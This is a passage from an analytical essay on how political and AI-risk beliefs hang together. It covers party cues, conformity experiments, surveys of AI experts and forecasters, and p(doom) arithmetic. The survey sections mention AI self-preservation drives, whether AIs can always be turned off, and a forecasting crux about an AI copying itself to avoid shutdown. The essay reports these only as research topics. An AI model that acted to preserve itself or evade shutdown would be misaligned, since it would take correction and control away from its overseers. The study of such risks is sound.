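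Turney estimates that 10 to 30 percent of Americans could place the parties or candidates on most issues in the 1970s, compared with 50 to 60 percent in 2012–16. The increase was about as large among people with little general knowledge or weak party loyalty as among the most engaged. He attributes the increase to polarization among politicians, which made the parties' differences clearer and gave people more reason to notice them.

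The spread of placement knowledge could help explain, to a limited extent, why constraint has risen since the 1970s. About a quarter of the public gained this knowledge, and people who have it show correlations about .3 higher than people who don't. Even if the knowledge caused the whole difference, the average correlation for the public would have risen by only about .08.

Surveys may also underestimate what less educated people know. Respondents usually place each party on a seven-point scale with few labels. In a survey of registered California voters, Turney tried a three-point scale with a description of each position. Among the 129 people with no college education, 84 percent of placements were correct with the new scale and 68 percent with the old one. The format made no clear difference for the other respondents. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that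 some people who seemed not to know the parties' positions were only confused by the scale.

### Following leaders and groups

Observing people when their party's positions change helps show whether they adopt those positions. Macy and colleagues cite an example from the political scientist John Zaller. In 1971 Richard Nixon, a Republican president, imposed wage and price controls, an unusual policy for his party, and ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their minds about them. Because Nixon moved first, the voters cannot have chosen him for a view they did not yet hold. Some may have concluded from his decision that inflation was worse than they had thought, but they were still following his lead.

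Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people to test how common this is. He concluded that voters often choose a politician for reasons other than policy and then adopt that politician's positions. Turney cites other research which found that people who discovered a conflict between their party and their policy views changed their views more often than their party. Some people do switch parties over an issue they care about, but Turney expects them to then adopt many of the new party's other positions.

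People can also learn packages of opinions from social groups. Elder and O'Brian (2022), in *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems*, return to Converse's idea that these groups organize people's opinions. Turney's example is a member of the National Rifle Association who meets other gun enthusiasts, notices that many are Republicans, and comes to associate gun ownership with the party. The member may then pick up Republican positions on taxes or abortion without reading any political news. This would help explain how placement knowledge spread among people who pay little attention to politics.

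### Knowing a norm and departing from it

People who know their side's positions do not always share them. Researchers have usually assumed that someone with mixed liberal and conservative opinions does not know which opinions go together. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup tested this by measuring people's own opinions separately from their knowledge of what their side expected.

Researchers surveyed 497 liberals and 464 conservatives about 16 issues. For each issue, participants said how much other members of their group would approve of their voting for a candidate who supported a particular policy. About half played a coordination game in which they could win $2 if their answer on a randomly chosen issue matched the most common answer in their group. A conservative in the game who personally favoured more immigration therefore had a reason to report honestly that other conservatives would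 disapprove.

Groenendyk and colleagues counted a group as having a norm on an issue if a majority expected approval or a majority expected disapproval. Most issues had one, but conservatives had no clear norm on spending for health care or childcare, and liberals had none on legalizing prostitution. Both groups expected approval for supporting more education spending. A researcher who called conservatives inconsistent for supporting it would therefore be imposing a package of opinions that conservatives themselves did not recognize.

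People knew the liberal and conservative packages of opinions better than they followed them. A single liberal–conservative dimension explained 52 percent of the variation in what people thought their group expected, but only 37 percent of the variation in their own opinions. Groenendyk and colleagues called people who knew a norm and departed from it "pragmatists", and those who did not know it "innocents". On at least one issue, 63 percent of liberals and 73 percent of conservatives were pragmatists. The average person in each group knew the norm in a little under two fifths of the cases where they departed from it.

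People with more education and political knowledge were less likely to be innocents, but neither trait predicted whether someone would knowingly depart from a norm, while strength of identity did. People who identified most strongly as liberal or conservative took their group's position 35 percentage points more often than those who identified most weakly. Almost all of this difference came from fewer knowing departures. However, people may identify weakly with a group because they disagree with it, so this does not show that identity causes conformity.

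To test for conformity more directly, Groenendyk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to describe their group's norms either before or after giving their own opinions. Thinking about the norms first brought people's opinions closer to the norms they perceived, by an average of 0.28 points on a ten-point scale for liberals and 0.22 for conservatives. These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a second study, people chose among specific policies on gay rights and immigration, and thinking about norms first again made them less likely to depart from their group.

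Groenendyk and colleagues attribute this to pressure to conform, because the questions gave people no new information. But the survey was anonymous and online, so nobody could punish participants for disagreeing. They may have felt pressure anyway, out of habit or loyalty. They may also have treated their group's view as evidence once the questions reminded them of it.

The researchers also ran the experiment with people who identified as neither liberal nor conservative, asking them questions about one of those groups. Question order had no statistically significant effect on them, as the conformity explanation predicts. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among liberals, so this comparison adds little to the evidence for conformity.

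### The social theory of left and right

In *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023), Hyrum Lewis and Verlan Lewis apply the social explanation to the whole political spectrum. They argue that left and right are tribes, and that each side's positions are linked only by the people who hold them, not by an underlying value or disposition. In their view, people join a side first, adopt its positions, and then find a story that makes the positions seem to belong together.

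The changing positions of the American parties support this theory. Macy and colleagues mention recent reversals on free trade and American leadership of NATO. If the Republican package came from a single principle, it is hard to see how so many people could reverse part of it and remain loyal Republicans. The parallel worlds show how the same two groups can acquire different packages. The research on placement knowledge suggests that many people hold a package only if they have learned which side it belongs to.

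But people can change position while following the same principle. Someone who wants to protect factory workers might support free trade while their country's factories are exporting successfully, and oppose it once foreign competition starts forcing those factories to close. To show that no principle is involved, a critic would need to find people who changed position when nothing relevant to the principle had changed.

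There is also evidence that people choose sides partly by their values, since needs for security and certainty predicted traditional cultural views in many countries. If those views attract people to conservative parties, the choice of side is not arbitrary, even if they learn their economic views from the party. Freeder and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a voter joins the Republicans because of abortion, adopts the party's position on guns, and then becomes more attached to the party because of guns. A survey taken at the end would find sincere opinions on both issues, but could not show that the voter joined because of abortion and got the opinion on guns from the party.

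Adopting a party's position can also be reasonable. Nobody has time to study every policy, and Turney describes a long tradition in political science that treats party positions as a useful shortcut. On this view, people reason about which party best represents their values or interests, then trust it on questions they have not examined.

How good this reasoning is depends on how the party arrived at its positions. If a party works out its view of health insurance from values that a voter shares, its position is evidence of what those values imply. But if the party opposes gun control mainly to keep the support of gun owners, its position gives an opponent of abortion no reason to oppose gun control too. Freeder and colleagues, following Converse, think politicians often combine positions for strategic reasons like keeping a group's support.

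Researchers could distinguish trust from loyalty by seeing how voters react when they learn that their party chose its position on an issue to win over a particular group. The position then loses its value as evidence, so voters who use the party as a source of information should become less willing to follow it on that issue, while voters who follow out of loyalty should be less affected.

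## How AI risk beliefs hang together among experts, forecasters and the public

Most surveys about AI risk report only the average answer to each question, which cannot show whether a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to others. Field's survey of AI experts is the most direct attempt to find out.

### Beliefs about tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

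| Statement (abridged) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
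| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose own welfare matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. People with this "controllable tool" cluster of beliefs also wanted developers to build AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Opinions on whether AIs could be moral patients had little relation to these other beliefs.

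Field doesn't report using a clustering procedure, a statistical method for sorting people or beliefs into groups. He appears to have identified the clusters from a diagram of the most strongly correlated statements, which joined two of them only if they correlated at .25 or more. Because the diagram leaves out weaker correlations, it can't show how tightly the nine beliefs hang together overall.

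The two clusters might also be opposite ends of one scale, since all three "tool" statements minimize the danger and both "agent" statements emphasize it. As in the American election surveys of the 1950s, some participants probably tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. This strengthens the correlations between statements on the same side and weakens the negative correlations between statements on opposite sides, so one scale can look like two clusters.

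Many participants did not fit neatly into either cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

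Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the 111 respondents, or about ten people. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Even seven people could have noticeably affected the correlations. If about 85 people rated the statements, and thinking risks are overstated was unrelated to thinking we can turn AIs off both among safety researchers and among everyone else, the difference between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about .13 between the beliefs. Part of the apparent package of beliefs among AI experts may therefore be a difference between one small group and the rest.

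Safety researchers differed from academics by more than 1.6 points on whether we can turn AIs off and whether the risks are overstated, but by only 0.36 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. This is odd if safety researchers believe in the danger because they expect such drives, since the groups should then disagree about the drives roughly as much as they do about the danger. But an average of seven ratings is imprecise, and the real difference on self-preservation could be much larger. The one-point difference on moral patients is uncertain for the same reason. If it is real, it is interesting, because a belief about the welfare of AIs has no obvious bearing on whether we can control them.

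### Knowing the camp's vocabulary

Field also asked participants how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Twenty-one percent said they knew the idea well or fairly well. The article's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it. According to a table in the article, 37 percent knew at least a little about the idea, and the other 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

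Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AIs more capable than people. Only 15 percent of those who knew this idea well or fairly well thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and they meet others who use these terms. Familiarity with the terms may therefore partly measure contact with people who are worried about AI, just as placement knowledge measures contact with party politics.

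In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided AGI and existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. Field takes this resistance as support for the idea of coherent worldviews. The experiment was too weak to support much, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text.

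### Disagreement among people who are worried

People who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about why. In August 2020, 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance received a survey on how likely each of five causes would be, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), 75 of them (56 percent) responded. The causes were a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that had learned to seek influence, AIs that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

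The median researcher gave each of these causes between 10 and 12.5 percent, and gave 20 percent to causes not on the list. Individual researchers disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For every cause, at least one person gave 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two causes no more than 10 percent each. The answers for different causes were only weakly correlated, partly because a person who gives more probability to one cause has less left for the others. Even so, these researchers did not agree on how a catastrophe would happen. If they learned their beliefs from one another, they seem to have learned the conclusion more than the details. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's public release, so their views may have changed since then.

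In a more recent survey, from February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk estimated the year by which AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answers were 2033 and 25 percent. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −.25.

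The correlation is in the direction Heninger's critic predicted, but much weaker than the critic expected. One answer explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, and with 59 people the correlation is barely distinguishable from zero. But the people invited to the meeting already took the danger seriously, and half of them expected AGI to arrive between 2031 and 2036. Correlations tend to be weaker in a group whose members differ so little. The two beliefs might be more strongly correlated among a wider range of people, including those who think AGI is a century away.

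The attendees also said where the field should direct its resources. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AIs taking over, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. A larger majority, 43 of the 59, wanted more attention to the risk that people use AI to seize power. One critic pointed out that the organizers had recommended memos by prominent members of the community that argued for this. An organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, a survey that records only priorities cannot show whether attendees judged the matter for themselves or picked up the view from respected colleagues.

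### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and debating online and in video calls.

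Among the concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent. Among the sceptics, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the growing response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had followed the release of GPT-4 a few weeks before the project began. So news about one premise, whether society will act in time, changed their conclusion. This fits the reasoning explanation, although the evidence is three people's accounts of their own thinking.

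The organizers chose participants who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not a finding. The questions that divided the two groups are more informative.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
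| AI kills over 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, a premise the concerned group considered important. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every field, how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their expectations for the next thousand years were fairly similar. Some sceptics also said that even a 1 percent risk of extinction was alarmingly high, and several agreed with the concerned group that the problem deserved attention.

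Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The summaries showed that the groups disagreed about which outcome required a long chain of events, and therefore about how to calculate p(doom). Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

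Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to predict how their beliefs would change. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be settled by 2030 and whose answers would alter their forecasts of catastrophe. They gave the probability of each event and their forecast if it happened. In effect, people were reporting their own dynamic constraint. Suppose that someone with a p(doom) of 25 percent thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening and would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent. For their beliefs to be consistent, they must raise it to 29.7 percent if the event does not happen, because

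.20 × 6.2 + .80 × 29.7 = 25.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of only about 5 percent.

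The beliefs could still be connected despite the small average. In the example above, one event would reduce the person's estimate by three quarters, but they do not expect it to happen. A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how large the expected change can be. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance that they will later raise that estimate to 1 percent. And people may misjudge how they would react, so a stated change is weaker evidence than an observed one.

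### Worldviews, circles and a general pessimism

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap between sceptical and concerned participants to broader worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed when more intelligent species, such as humans, spread to new places. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. This fits the suggestion that sceptics have a "conservative epistemology".

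The two groups also had different social circles. Most of the sceptics were known for their forecasting, while the concerned participants were recommended by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, or at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project. The participants' different habits of thought could have led them into those circles, or they could have learned those habits there. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they acknowledge that conformity could also explain it.

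An earlier tournament offers a little support for a more general pessimism. In 2022 the institute asked specialists and superforecasters about several threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Specialists also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much greater for AI. General pessimism would produce higher estimates for every threat, but so would specialists' tendency to worry about the threats they study. The comparison would be more useful if it showed whether the same people gave high estimates for several unrelated threats.

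Track records do not yet show which group to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### Larger panels of experts

The institute now surveys a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which included 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. Disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51 percent of the variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49 percent. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. This suggests that the professions don't each teach their members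 a different set of beliefs, though there could still be camps that cut across professions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey round from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Experts therefore see a connection between the pace of AI and its danger, but they may have made that connection only because the survey presented the two scenarios. The results also don't show whether people who expect rapid progress give higher estimates of catastrophe without a specified scenario.

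Superforecasters thought a serious AI accident more likely than the public did, but they were also more hopeful about AI's overall effect, so the two groups do not divide simply into optimists and pessimists. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the public's median was 35 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a round held in April and May, 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Both answers follow naturally from expecting AI to be powerful. Within each group, however, the people who expect accidents may well be the least hopeful.

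The panel also provides some evidence of stability. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer. But the average answers were all close to 8 out of 10, and if most people answer between 7 and 9, many will stay within a point of their earlier answer even if they choose at random in that range each time.

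### Objections to the questions

Some researchers think surveys of AI risk favour the people who are worried about it. The best-known survey, by the organization AI Impacts, asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of those who answered gave 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume developers would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction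 without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, one of the survey's leaders, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

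A probability of extinction given in answer to a direct question may not reflect much prior concern, although asking does not create the belief that extinction is possible, and researchers could hardly study p(doom) without asking about it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and suggests that existential threats were not a widespread concern. A researcher could leave extinction out of that answer and still give it a 5 percent chance on the AI Impacts survey. Converse found that people who raised a subject without prompting gave more stable answers about it, so the two kinds of question may measure different things.

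Wording that raises everyone's estimate by the same amount would not change the correlations between beliefs, so the greater danger for studying belief packages is that committed sceptics like Dietterich stay away. The remaining respondents would then differ less from one another, which could change the correlations. Telling people to assume that human-level AI will arrive has a related effect, because it removes disagreement about one of the premises.

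Another wording problem affected the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. An early question asked experts which of three scenarios of AI progress the panel would choose in 2030 as the best match for reality, but the report treated their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this was a mistake. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks the other panelists will be slow to recognize it would answer differently if asked for the probabilities directly. The institute corrected its description but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. Answers that mix experts' views of AI with their views of other experts are a poor measure of either, and their correlations with other beliefs would be hard to interpret.

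Estimates of p(doom) also depend heavily on who answers and what they assume. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate after the event was 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But the question was conditional on unimpeded AI development, so someone who expected governments to intervene could give a high estimate there and a much lower one on a survey without that condition.

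### Parties and the public

If the American parties took clear and opposite positions on AI risk, voters could learn a package of beliefs about it from them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, suggests that the parties differed more over policy than over AI's impacts. Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation and of policies on AI safety, fairness and unemployment. By 2023, however, a majority of the Republican officials had come to support regulation, a sign that the gap was narrowing.

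A general view of government could explain this pattern. An official who distrusts regulation has a reason to oppose rules for AI however dangerous they think it is. Opinions about regulating AI, but not about its impacts, would then belong to an existing set of political beliefs. Voters who followed these officials could learn which party more strongly favored regulating AI without learning which one considered it more dangerous.

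National Republican leaders have sent a clearer signal on content moderation, the removal or restriction of material online. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that they have presented it as politically biased and a threat to free speech. This gives Republican voters a reason to oppose AI systems that moderate speech, but no reason to hold a particular view on when AGI will arrive or whether people could switch it off. The study also suggests that Republicans may be more accepting of moderation in the name of safety, because conservatives often emphasize security and protection. A party's position on one AI issue is therefore a poor guide to its position on others. The surveys of local officials are several years old, and party leaders may have taken more distinct positions since.

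*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that "identifiable evaluative principles" organize public opinion on AI regulation, which would be a case of vertical constraint. In its experiment, people in several countries chose between descriptions of AI regulation. They tended to prefer safety to innovation, public authority to self-regulation by companies, and international to national rules.

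But average preferences can look more principled than individual people's preferences. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer safety to innovation and 60 percent prefer international rules, but the two preferences are unrelated. A majority would hold each preference, but only 36 percent of people would hold both, and knowing one of a person's preferences would not help to predict the other. The study also compared people who see different amounts of risk in AI, which is more relevant to constraint. Such comparisons can show whether people who see more danger also prefer stricter rules, but not how beliefs about separate premises of AI risk fit together.

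### Comparing elites with the public

Converse found that elites' opinions predicted one another better than the public's did. Existing surveys show that elites and the public have different beliefs about AI, but these differences do not establish that elites' beliefs are more tightly connected. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found systematic differences between the two groups in attitudes to regulation, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel generally expect faster progress than the public does. The public could expect slower progress than experts and still have beliefs that are just as tightly connected.

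The few correlations between AI risk beliefs described here come from elites. Field's are from a small sample of AI experts, and those from 2020 and 2026 are from people who work on AI risk. They are mostly weak, apart from the strongest links in Field's diagram. The correlation of −.25 between the date of AGI and the level of risk is not obviously stronger than the ties Converse found among the American public. To test Converse's contrast between elites and the public, a researcher would have to ask both groups the same questions about several premises and compare the correlations within each group.

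Even then, the answers could be hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as a risk they would never accept from an aeroplane. If members of the public mean different things by the same number, their p(doom) will be a noisier measure than an expert's, which would weaken its correlations with their other beliefs.

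Existing surveys could answer some of these questions if researchers published correlations as well as averages. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks to be more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. An average for each risk doesn't show whether the experts who gave high estimates for one risk also gave high estimates for unrelated ones, as they would if there were a general factor of doom.

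## Where the comparison with politics holds and where it fails

A person can oppose higher taxes and hold any view on abortion without contradiction. Beliefs about AI risk logically constrain each other more, because many of them are probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will ever arrive cannot consistently think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe. Correlations among these beliefs should therefore be interpreted differently from correlations among political opinions.

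### Correlations that follow from arithmetic

Suppose that three things must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, with probabilities a, b and c, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Then p(doom) = a × b × c. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log p(doom) = log a + log b + log c.

Now imagine a population in which the three terms on the right vary independently and by the same amount, each with a variance of v. Their sum has a variance of 3v. The covariance between log a and the sum, which measures how far they vary together, is v, because log a varies with itself and is unrelated to the other two terms. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the correlation between a premise and the conclusion is

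v ÷ √(v × 3v) = 1/√3, or about .58.

Nobody in this population belongs to a camp, has a gloomy temperament or copies anyone else. Yet each premise predicts the conclusion better than one political opinion predicts another among the best-informed Americans who know where the parties stand. Turney's average for that group was .48.

If one premise has twice the standard deviation of each of the other two, it correlates with the conclusion at .82, while the others correlate with it at .41. A premise can therefore seem central to a worldview only because people disagree about it most. For people who think that many things must go right for humanity to survive, the same calculation applies to the logarithm of the probability of survival.

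Correlations between premises are more informative than correlations between a premise and p(doom). If every pair of premises correlated at .25 instead of zero, a modest package, the correlation between each premise and the conclusion would rise only from .58 to .71. Noise could easily hide that difference. If both questions had a reliability of .50, a true correlation of .58 would appear as .29. In the February 2026 survey, the expected date of AGI and the level of risk correlated at −.25, which is close to that in size. This result may be explained entirely by one belief being a premise of the other.

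Some premises are also tied together by the rules of probability. Anyone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2035 must give it at least a 40 percent chance by 2050. But a person can consistently combine any view on whether AI systems will have goals of their own with any view on whether governments will act in time. Only correlations between premises like the second pair, where neither entails the other, can help us tell whether reasoning, dispositions or social learning explains why people hold them together.

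Field's "controllable tool" cluster contains three beliefs: AIs will be tools without goals, we can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. The first two are separate premises that would support the third. The first also supports the second, since a system without goals has no reason to resist being turned off.

### Values in disputes about facts

Most research on constraint concerns what people want, while AI risk beliefs mainly concern what is true or will happen. Research on nuclear power and climate change suggests that values and group loyalties can matter a great deal for factual beliefs too, even though evidence can show that such beliefs are wrong.

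*Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) compared the views of several American leadership groups. On a seven-point scale of nuclear safety, 98.7 percent of nuclear energy experts chose 5 or higher, against 6.4 percent of representatives of public interest groups. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (Pollock, Lilie and Vittes, 1993) reports these figures and adds that gender was the only background characteristic to rival liberalism and alienation in explaining elites' views. Rothman and Lichter proposed that concern about new technologies partly stood in for criticism of American society. Their evidence has a familiar weakness, because one of the nine questions in their measure of liberalism was about the environment.

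Pollock and colleagues asked when ordinary people connect an issue to their values. On "easy" issues, people constantly meet others who offer them a simple way to get from a value to an opinion. On "hard" issues, which are technical and seldom discussed, people make the connection only if they are paying attention and the elites involved in the debate supply it. In survey data from 1989–90, the public understood nuclear power through the same values that elites favoured and the media promoted, and people who followed politics more closely were more polarized by those values. This is vertical constraint, in which values shape opinions on specific issues, but social learning seems to have been necessary to produce it. AI risk is plainly a hard issue in Pollock and colleagues' sense.

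Values may also determine which dangers a person worries about. According to Pollock and colleagues, a theory by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky implies that people who favour social hierarchy should worry less than egalitarians about technical risks like nuclear power, but more about a disease like AIDS, which they would see as a threat to the social order. This is a prediction, not a finding, but if it is right, a general tendency to worry would not explain either group's beliefs well.

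The best-known study of values and factual beliefs is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults how much risk climate change posed, from 0 to 10. They also tested people's knowledge of basic science and their ability to use numbers. One of the number questions was about a bat that costs $1.00 more than a ball, when the two together cost $1.10. (The ball costs five cents, though many people answer ten.)

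Concern about climate change was slightly lower among people with higher scores, correlating at −.05 with science literacy and at −.09 with numeracy. If people underestimate climate change because they do not understand the science, those with higher scores should have been more concerned.

Values mattered far more. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike collective interference with individual choices, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite values, rated it at 7.4. Party loyalty could not account for this gap, because the average member of each group was an independent who only leaned towards a party. The two groups still differed by more than political orientation would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

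The gap was also wider among people who scored higher on a combined test of science literacy and numeracy. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of .08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−.12). The gap on nuclear power widened too. Kahan and colleagues tentatively infer that people who are good at technical reasoning use it to fit the evidence to their group's position, and they say this needs experimental testing.

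The widening was small compared with the gap itself. Test scores explained less than 1 percent of the variation in concern in one group and about 1.4 percent in the other. Noise could also explain the widening, because people who find science and numbers difficult may give less reliable survey answers, including about values, which would make the gap look narrower among them. The study is much better evidence that values divide people over factual questions than that scientific knowledge makes the division worse.

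### Prior beliefs and trusted sources

Experiments seem to support Kahan and colleagues' interpretation, but they share a problem. In a 2013 experiment that Kahan ran alone, Americans took a short test of reflective thinking and then judged whether it was valid. Kahan had told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when told the first, and people on the right when told the second. This difference was greatest among those who had scored highest on the test.

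Loyalty to one's side would explain this, but so would ordinary reasoning from existing beliefs. Someone convinced that the climate is warming has a reason to doubt a test of good thinking on which people who deny it do better. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experiments often cannot separate the two explanations. In some experiments, including Kahan's, participants are told that the same research reached either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In others, the same information is attributed to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Besides political motivation, the first method changes whether the information fits what participants already believe, and the second may change how much they trust it. In another article, Tappin and colleagues cite James Druckman and Mary McGrath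 (2019), among others, on how hard it is to distinguish politically biased beliefs from unbiased ones.

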